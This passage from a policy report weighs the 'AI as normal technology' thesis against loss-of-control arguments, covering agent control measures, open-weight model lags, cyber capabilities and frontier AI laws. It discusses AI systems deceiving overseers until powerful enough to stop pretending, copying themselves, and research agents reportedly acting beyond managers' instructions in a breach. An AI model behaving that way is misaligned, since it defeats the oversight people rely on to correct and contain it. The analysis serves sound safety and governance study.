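Narayanan and Kapoor divide the chain into four stages. The table's examples come from Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, and the obstacles come from the original essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is limited |
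| Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A model that usually works may still be too unreliable for the job |
| Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks |
| Organisations and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation | Firms have to reorganise, and some changes need new rules |

The last stage can take the longest. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

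Mistakes also make people cautious. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

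They also distinguish access to AI from use of it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, but they show how far use can lag behind a capability that is already available.

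### Capability and power

The safety argument starts by distinguishing capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because of better tools and more knowledge. Likewise, an AI system might be very capable but have very little power. A model that can find flaws in banking software has one of the skills needed to rob a bank, but it can't rob one without a connection to the bank's computers, and the bank may fix the flaws first.

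Loss of control therefore takes two steps. Greater capability has to give AI systems more power, and that power has to escape human control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step, so they concentrate on giving powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

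Narayanan and Kapoor think this is feasible partly because they doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception because it depends on rapid calculation. When a real task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a limited tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and other political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

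Humans are limited by more than speed, though. AlphaFold predicts protein structures that biologists couldn't work out by thinking harder, and OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem after mathematicians had failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people built and directed these systems, so the achievements belong to people working with AI. That reply is reasonable when people understand the work and can redirect it, but less reassuring when thousands of agents pursue a broad goal for days and their managers see only the results.

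### Control without trusting the model

A request to a chatbot for a persuasive email to a company's staff could come from a marketing department or from a criminal who wants the staff's passwords, and the text could be identical. A developer therefore can't train the model to refuse the criminals without also blocking honest customers. Narayanan and Kapoor made this argument in an earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), and concluded that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training.

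They take the same approach to systems that act against their users' intentions. For example, a company that uses an agent to pay its suppliers might protect itself as follows.

1. The agent can read invoices but has no access to payroll or customer records. Security engineers call this "least privilege".
2. A separate program monitors the payments and sends unusual ones to a person.
3. If total payments in an hour exceed a fixed limit, a circuit breaker stops them all.
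4. The bank holds each payment for a day, so that the company can cancel it.

None of these measures requires the agent to be honest. If it tried to steal, it could take only a limited amount, and the company would probably get the money back. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect people to approve every action, because reviewers would soon approve everything without looking, or their company would lose business to less careful rivals. They also suggest that simple, reliable AI systems could supervise more capable ones.

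They see deception by AI systems as an engineering problem, though an important one. Developers can inspect a model's internal workings, and better AI can help detect deception as well as commit it. A system would also have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored the traffic laws, its owner would switch it off and have it redesigned. This process should catch systems that misbehave openly. It is a much weaker check on a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, and such pretense is harder to rule out as models get better at telling tests from real use.

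Companies also need a reason to install safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where Waymo, a cautious company, became the leader in safety, while Cruise fell behind after losing its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. But they acknowledge that social media turned out differently, partly because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a feed than a crash to a car. The commercial incentive may be weaker still for a research model inside an AI company, because there are no customers to lose and outsiders may never hear of the model's mistakes.

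### Why slow adoption is not a safety argument

The guide divides the diffusion view into an economic argument and a safety argument. The economic argument is that better capabilities won't remove the obstacles to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone can accept either argument without the other. Readers often treat the two as a single claim that AI will change the world slowly and therefore safely.

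Slow adoption is a good reason to expect jobs to change gradually, but it gives little protection against catastrophe. Neither an AI system that copied itself to other computers nor a terrorist using AI would have to wait for organisations such as hospitals to retrain their staff. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves make the point about terrorists in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), where they write that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process by which organisations adopt technology.

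Averages can also hide a few reckless users. Suppose 990 of 1,000 organisations wait ten years before letting AI run anything important, and the other ten do so within a month. After a year, the economy looks almost unchanged. But if each of the ten has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, their combined risk is about 1%, however careful the other 990 are.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, responded to the original essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in which Scott Alexander makes a similar argument. He and his colleagues think the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a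 diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently measured different things, and neither shows that doctors were handing their decisions over to AI.

The AI Futures Project's argument depends more on AI companies, governments and armed forces than on doctors. AI companies are skilled users of AI, and little regulation slows them down. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. That is a sensible limit for an essay, but it excludes one of the areas where a mistake could kill the most people.

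In a related economic argument from 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to create more value by automating ordinary work across the economy than by automating research. If they are right, developers have a strong reason to sell their best systems widely, and the public is more likely to see powerful AI coming. But economic value is a poor guide to risk. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses are a tiny part of the economy, yet an accident in one could kill more people than all the accidents in the world's shops. Similarly, an AI company's most dangerous work could be a research project that earns nothing, even if nearly all the company's income comes from office software.

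### If AI improves itself

Narayanan and Kapoor answer premise 4 most directly in the guide. They don't expect recursive self-improvement to produce superintelligence, because some obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the systems' technical design. A better algorithm would still need permission to treat patients, and it couldn't make a clinical trial finish sooner. It also couldn't learn how an unfamiliar factory works if nobody has written that down.

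On this view, AI could make its own software a thousand times better without gaining anything like a thousand times the power. The growth model in the previous section therefore doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't cover what the software can do in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor also thought in 2025 that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. METR's finding that AI has probably helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic makes that judgement look less secure, though people still do essential parts of the work.

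Outside obstacles don't hold back every use of AI equally. Many of the limits that delay AI's benefits are rules that a malicious user or a runaway system would break. Society requires drug trials because it wants medicines to be safe, but someone who wants to spread a disease has no reason to run one. Similarly, a thief doesn't need the customer trust that a company depends on. Physical limits are more dependable, because an attacker still has to obtain materials and get the biology to work.

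The AI Futures Project also doubts that the limits are fixed. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could expand real-world testing only gradually. Alexander and his colleagues reply that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so an AI system that learned as efficiently as a person would need far less testing. They add that a superintelligent system could help its developer overcome outside obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. The second reply assumes that the developer already has a superintelligent system, but whether such a system is possible is itself in dispute. The first reply is stronger because it requires only that AI come closer to learning as efficiently as people already do.

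Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Elsewhere in the guide they say that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong, not slightly wrong. The footnote is consistent with their argument, since they can believe that the important limits are external without being certain of it. But it means the diffusion view is least reliable in the situation premise 4 describes.

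### Whether internal use counts as deployment

The guide states that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Hugging Face breach is a clear counterexample if "deploy" means "release to customers", because OpenAI attributes the breach mainly to a research model that it used only internally. But it fits the diffusion view quite well if the word means "put to work", since OpenAI had set the agents to work on its own tests.

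The broader meaning of "deployment" makes more sense. A bank that uses a fraud detector on its own accounts has deployed it, even though no customer sees the program. An AI company whose agents write code and run experiments has deployed them too. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against large "AI organizations" that a developer controls and runs alongside ordinary institutions, because they think such designs give AI more autonomy and access to resources. Premise 4 describes a similar danger, so the two sides disagree partly about what "deployment" means.

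They still disagree about how much protection there is. When a company sells a model, product designers, customers, insurers and regulators can all notice a problem or refuse to use the model. When a company uses a model internally, it may also be the one that builds the model, chooses its tasks, sets its permissions and investigates its failures. That leaves only a few of Narayanan and Kapoor's many points of control, all held by the same company. The definition may also matter in law, since Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blames.

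The breach partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's safety argument. Researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable, according to Constantin's earlier article *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (2026). To stop it, defenders needed working isolation and people who acted on the warnings, not a new science of machine goals. But OpenAI let the evaluation continue despite early warnings. Ordinary safeguards that are adequate in principle can still fail because a busy company doesn't use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on companies using them nearly every time.

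Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue". They argue that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour, rather than on the company's test design and its managers' decisions, risk making the company's defence for it. This is close to the view of AI as a tool. They are right about responsibility, but the agents can still be called rogue, because they did something that no manager had asked for, even though managers chose the conditions. If a far more capable model did the same, a court could still hold the company liable, but by then the harm might be irreversible.

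### Safeguards against a cleverer opponent

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful, but mainly while AI systems are close to human level. Its response compares ordinary security with defence against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. A good password will stop most criminals but not a well-funded spy agency that is determined to get in, so intelligence services also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. The project argues that people facing a superintelligent system would likewise need it not to want to harm them, because they couldn't rely on keeping it out.

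Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that Alexander mostly talks past them. He treats recursive self-improvement as the central question, while they think external limits make it secondary. He also argues that evolution had no reason to make people as good as possible at forecasting, so machines could do better. But they never claimed that biology sets the limit. They think people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve. Because of such misunderstandings, they declined to answer him point by point and offered moderated conversations instead.

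The complaint is fair about forecasting, but it doesn't answer the Mossad comparison. On either view, it is sensible to ask whether safeguards can hold against a system that is better at finding weaknesses than the people guarding it. Narayanan and Kapoor have to answer that the guards will have AI too. That could work if the guards' AI is nearly as capable as the system it watches, doesn't share its flaws and does what the guards want. The last condition brings back some of the alignment problem that control was supposed to avoid, although simpler systems might be easier to trust.

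The two sides also disagree about how to treat a risk that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help find out. They compare it with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast both with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes from unpredictable events and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

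The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction fails, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. The AI Futures Project also gives the example of early March 2020, when waiting for certainty about a global pandemic would have meant acting too late. Some people then considered a pandemic too speculative to worry about because the virus might not spread as easily outside China.

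This is a good argument against ignoring speculative risks, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose to ignore them. They want governments to fund research on AI risks, require companies to report failures, protect whistleblowers and build early warning systems. Their own example also supports caution, since nobody would have advised astronomers to stop watching YR4 because the risk might turn out to be zero. The dispute is over whether governments should restrict AI development before the evidence is available.

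### Misuse and resilience

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the diffusion view's economic claims but not its safety claims. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), he concluded that the dangers in areas such as hacking and biology could justify extraordinary government powers. Kapoor and Narayanan base their reply on the balance between attack and defence, since a capability that helps both sides does less harm if defenders gain more from it.

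Kapoor and Narayanan take software as their main example. For years, programs called fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human expert could match, by bombarding other programs with unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have deeper access to their own systems and can fix what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that a 15-year-old could once bring down major shopping sites. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

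Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access under Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. Kapoor and Narayanan apply the diffusion view to this case and call such efforts important but insufficient. Restricting access may help for a while, but they think open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should consider loss of control as well as misuse. Fixing software flaws helps in both cases. But if the worry is what the model might do by itself, Anthropic also has to guard against a system it already runs, and choosing trustworthy customers doesn't help with that.

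Kapoor and Narayanan would rather strengthen society's ability to withstand and recover from harm (resilience) than try to limit who has powerful AI (nonproliferation). Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so governments would need ever stricter controls over models and research to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. If those controls failed, a society that relied on them would be unprepared.

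The two policies can also work together. Suppose a new model can break into hospital software, open-weight models will match it in six months, and hospitals need two years to fix the flaws. If the developer releases the model at once, hospitals are exposed for two years. If it holds the model back, they are exposed for 18 months. If funding and AI tools also cut the repair time to six months, they may not be exposed at all. The delay is useful mainly because of what defenders do with it, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, but without the delay defenders would have no head start.

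Biology is a harder test of the diffusion view. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies whether or not AI is involved. The original essay goes further, saying that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. That underestimates the effect of more attempts. If ten groups a year attempt an attack and screening stops 90% of them, one gets through. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,000, screening has to stop 99.9% for only one to get through. The same kind of defence may work, but it has to be far better, and a society can't recover from a pandemic as quickly as a company can patch a program.

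Resilience also depends on government action. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it requires money from legislators, cooperation between agencies and help for thousands of local organisations, and that the US government has a poor record on all of these. They think this is why emergency restrictions on a few companies look so attractive. The explanation is convincing, but that poor record also weakens their case, because defences can't reduce the risk if nobody builds them.

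Narayanan and Kapoor see dependence on a few leading AI companies as a danger in itself, which is a different concern from the concentration claim that the danger lies within those companies. They argue that a flaw in one widely used model can spread to every product built on it, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They therefore favour competition and open-weight models, though they concede that both could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course. That may not be possible with open weights, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

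## How few developers are at the frontier, and what regulators do about it

Premise 5 is that only a few developers have general systems at or near the level that could cause a catastrophe. If METR is right that the models of mid-2026 weren't capable enough, no developer had reached that level by then. The number of developers at the frontier still matters because it is the best guide to how many would reach that level first.

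### Counting the frontier

In October 2026, models from three companies led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with 166 points.

A looser definition of the frontier includes more companies. In data that Epoch AI published in late May, OpenAI's best model scored about 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta each had a model within 5 points of it, and at least three Chinese companies (Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai) had one within 10. For comparison, about 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months later. "A few" could therefore mean three companies or seven, but either number is tiny compared with the millions of models on the Hugging Face Hub.

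These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test. In December, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model is clearly ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest product, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A rival could have a similar unreleased model without disclosing it, so public rankings are better evidence of who is selling frontier systems than of who has the most capable one.

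### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that dangerous abilities will stay with a few companies. Epoch AI measured how far they lagged behind the leading models from January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test is lenient because an open model passes if it scores higher in just 5% of the statistical resamples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

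Both figures may be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones. Epoch also had to leave out unreleased models. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). If a developer held a model back for that long, an open model four months behind the released product would be ten months behind the developer.

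Open-weight models have lagged by similar amounts in hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which it considered the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old closed models on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of hacking ability, at the level of the closed frontier six or seven months earlier.

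The lag varies from one open model to another. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The lag also shows no clear trend. Epoch's average for general ability rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, while AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk. But nearly all these estimates fall between three and ten months.

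### Few now, many later

A lag of this length supports premise 5 at any given moment, but not over several years. An ability that only three companies have in January may be available to anyone with enough computers by December. The amount of hardware needed also falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within about a year.

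Suppose an ability is dangerous for five years, until society has built defences against it, and open-weight models match it after six months. For the first tenth of that period, only the leading developers have it. If the monthly risk stayed constant, 90% of the risk would come after the ability had spread. For 90% to fall in the first six months, the monthly risk would have to be 81 times as high then as later.

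Whether such a ratio is plausible depends on the kind of catastrophe. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous even when better models exist elsewhere, and it is probably more dangerous once thousands of strangers can use it without safeguards. A system's chance of taking control away from people, however, depends on the strength of the opposition. A system that could overpower everyone in one year might have little chance three years later against defenders with much better AI. The spread of open-weight models therefore weakens the concentration claim much more for misuse than for loss of control.

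The same lag in time means a bigger gap in ability when progress is faster. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. On those estimates, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Followers could also fall further behind if progress came in a few large jumps, contrary to Hanson's view of innovation.

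### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations shows how a company can hold back an ability for a time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence that the model was unusually dangerous. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was two or three months ahead.

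Those benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch found it much less clear that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. At 21 organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations looking for such flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

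On June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Many more people could then use the system, but Anthropic still held the weights, so it could watch for misuse and cut off customers. Nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model, and AISI notes that they can remove its safeguards and run copies where no one can monitor them.

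An open-weight model as strong as Mythos Preview may not be far off. In October, GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of roughly mid-March to mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview appeared, but that estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview itself. It could also take until May or June 2027. On the earlier trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level only in about November 2026, and open models six or seven months behind that trend would reach it the following May or June. AISI warned in July that its own results didn't show whether open models would repeat the closed models' jump that spring.

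In August, OpenAI expected open-source models to soon match the models behind the Hugging Face breach. Open models are already useful to attackers. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

Open models are useful to defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during OpenAI's breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that people drawing up lists of a few hundred approved organisations can't anticipate who will be attacked next, so most governments and businesses may have to build their defences on open models. It also argues that restricting access has moved the frontier elsewhere rather than reducing attacks. The first argument is strong, but the second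 goes too far. CAISI, a US government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models, so the restriction did give defenders some months.

### Computing power as a marker

Many laws define frontier systems by the amount of computation used to train them, because a developer can calculate it in advance. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the threshold of 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act but below the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's frontier AI law, SB 53.

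Both thresholds track ability poorly, and this matters more than the tenfold difference between them. The table uses Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5 and Grok 4.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Capability score | Above EU threshold | Above California threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
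| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, scores about the same as Grok 4, which used about 86 times as much computing power. Kimi K2.5 is below both thresholds, while the far weaker GPT-4 is above the European one.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts those stages too, so most of these models appear to fall outside its definition of a frontier model. A reader of the post pointed out that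 Kaplan's claim covers only most of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more.

Better methods let developers train equally able models with fewer operations. If methods improved threefold every year, training a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and would fall below the European threshold soon afterwards. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers. Neither threshold counts the computing power used after training to let a model reason for longer or to run thousands of copies.

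Lowering the threshold would catch more of the capable models, but also more old and weak ones. Regulators could measure ability directly instead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. The companies would not cross each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

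Loss is a more direct measure than computing power, but Kaplan notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Companies may also measure loss on different texts. OpenAI used its own code, so another company's figures wouldn't be comparable without a shared test. Any fixed limit could become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, on OpenAI's data, loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

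### What the laws cover

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It is closer than the European rules to the view that catastrophic AI risk lies with a few frontier general systems.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered by the strictest rules for general AI | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others that the European Commission designates |
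| Companies covered | The main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Developers of any size |
| Harm in question | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | "Systemic risk", which includes large effects that come from a model's wide reach |
| Internal use | Explicitly covered | Disputed |

SB 53 limits "catastrophic risk" to incidents in which a frontier model gives expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight. The harmful acts covered are cyberattacks and conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it. The law's threshold of 50 deaths is far below this report's definition of a catastrophe, but the incidents are small versions of those that premise 3 describes.

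Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks. As Pistillo notes, the plan has to cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its own frontier models. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These requirements adopt premise 4 more clearly than any others in these laws. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

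The law doesn't cover fraud detectors, scan readers or specialised biological tools. If an agent used a biological tool to help make a weapon, the law would apply to the agent's developer, provided the agent materially contributed to the harm. However, legislators could pass such a law without believing that nearly all catastrophic risk lies at the frontier. They may only think that the frontier's share is large and that existing laws don't cover it.

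New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no immediate danger to life. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Both state laws are at risk because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

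The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the AI Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. Its safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk, and lists four dangers that developers should assess in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to Pistillo, it also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In these respects the Code is close to the concentration claim. But the Act's definition of systemic risk also includes a model's reach, so a model could count because hundreds of millions of people use it, even if it is less capable than a rival's research system.

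### Internal use under the AI Act

Pistillo calls it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment at all. The question would arise if an American company kept a new model to itself and used it to write training code for a product it would later sell in Europe.

Part of the case for coverage is that the Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use. The Act also applies to companies outside the EU if people there use a system's output. The company might say that its model's only output is code, which stays in California. A regulator could reply that the code shaped a product that Europeans use.

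The rules on systemic risk are harder to apply because they cover models that a developer has placed on the market, and this one isn't for sale. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says that a model can count as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system, unless the model is used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that helps build the company's next product is arguably essential to that product, so the exception might not apply.

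The case against coverage relies on two exemptions for research. One applies to systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. The other applies to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. If automated AI research counts as scientific research, the first could exempt the use of AI that premise 4 treats as most dangerous. But a company that uses the model to build something to sell may also have a commercial purpose, in which case its use would not be solely for research.

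Pistillo argues that the apparently conflicting provisions can complement one another when read together. But until the question is settled, a company can't be certain of its duties, and regulators may hesitate to ask about a model they might have no authority over. SB 53 avoids most of this uncertainty by naming internal use directly.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should target the large companies that develop the most powerful AI rather than individual models. It could cover companies that spend above a set amount on AI research and development each year, perhaps $1 billion. Regulators would then examine how each company manages risk across all its work, much as banking supervisors examine a whole bank and not just its loans.

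The case for regulating companies by their AI spending, rather than models by their training compute, has grown stronger since 2025. Under a spending rule, a company that spends billions on AI remains covered even when a better method brings its newest model below 10²⁶ operations. Much of the risk from internal use also depends more on the company than on any one model. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The danger they pose depends on their permissions, who reviews their work and how well the company protects its model weights. Outside evaluators have also started to assess whole companies. METR, for example, assessed the pace of research across Anthropic.

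Companies already publish some of this information, but Pistillo and colleagues describe the disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own measures. They want a federal standards centre to develop common measures, starting with how far AI agents have taken over reviewing research and making decisions about it. These would let officials compare companies and notice if one stopped having people approve its large training runs.

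SB 53 is already partly company-based, because its main duties depend on revenue as well as computing power. But revenue is a poor test of which companies should have duties on internal use. A start-up could raise $5 billion, build a frontier system and use it only for research. It would have almost no revenue, so it would escape those duties even though it fits premise 4. A test based on spending would cover a company like this.

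A spending threshold can also miss dangerous developers. An efficient developer could reach a dangerous level of capability for less than $1 billion, particularly if it started from an open-weight model or copied the leaders' methods. Someone who stole a model would spend very little on research. These gaps matter more as abilities spread, so company-based rules work best during the months when only a few companies have a given ability. Regulators could combine Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach with tests of individual models, which would cover a small company whose system turned out to be unusually capable.

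### Systems in wide use

Critics can object that focusing on a handful of companies neglects the harm that ordinary systems do now. A hiring program that wrongly rejects people can affect millions of applicants and still fall far below any computing threshold. Officials and legislators also have limited time. A state that hires 20 AI specialists to read safety plans from five companies can't use the same people to check hospital software.

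The usual reply is that sector-specific rules can run alongside rules for frontier developers. The FDA's review of medical devices doesn't stop California from regulating frontier models. The AI Act contains both kinds of rule, with separate duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Different expertise is useful for each. A medical regulator knows how to run a trial of software that reads scans, but has no particular skill in checking whether a research agent could copy its own weights.

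This is a good answer on legal authority, but it doesn't provide staff or money. The concentration claim also doesn't justify neglecting these harms, because it is only about catastrophes.

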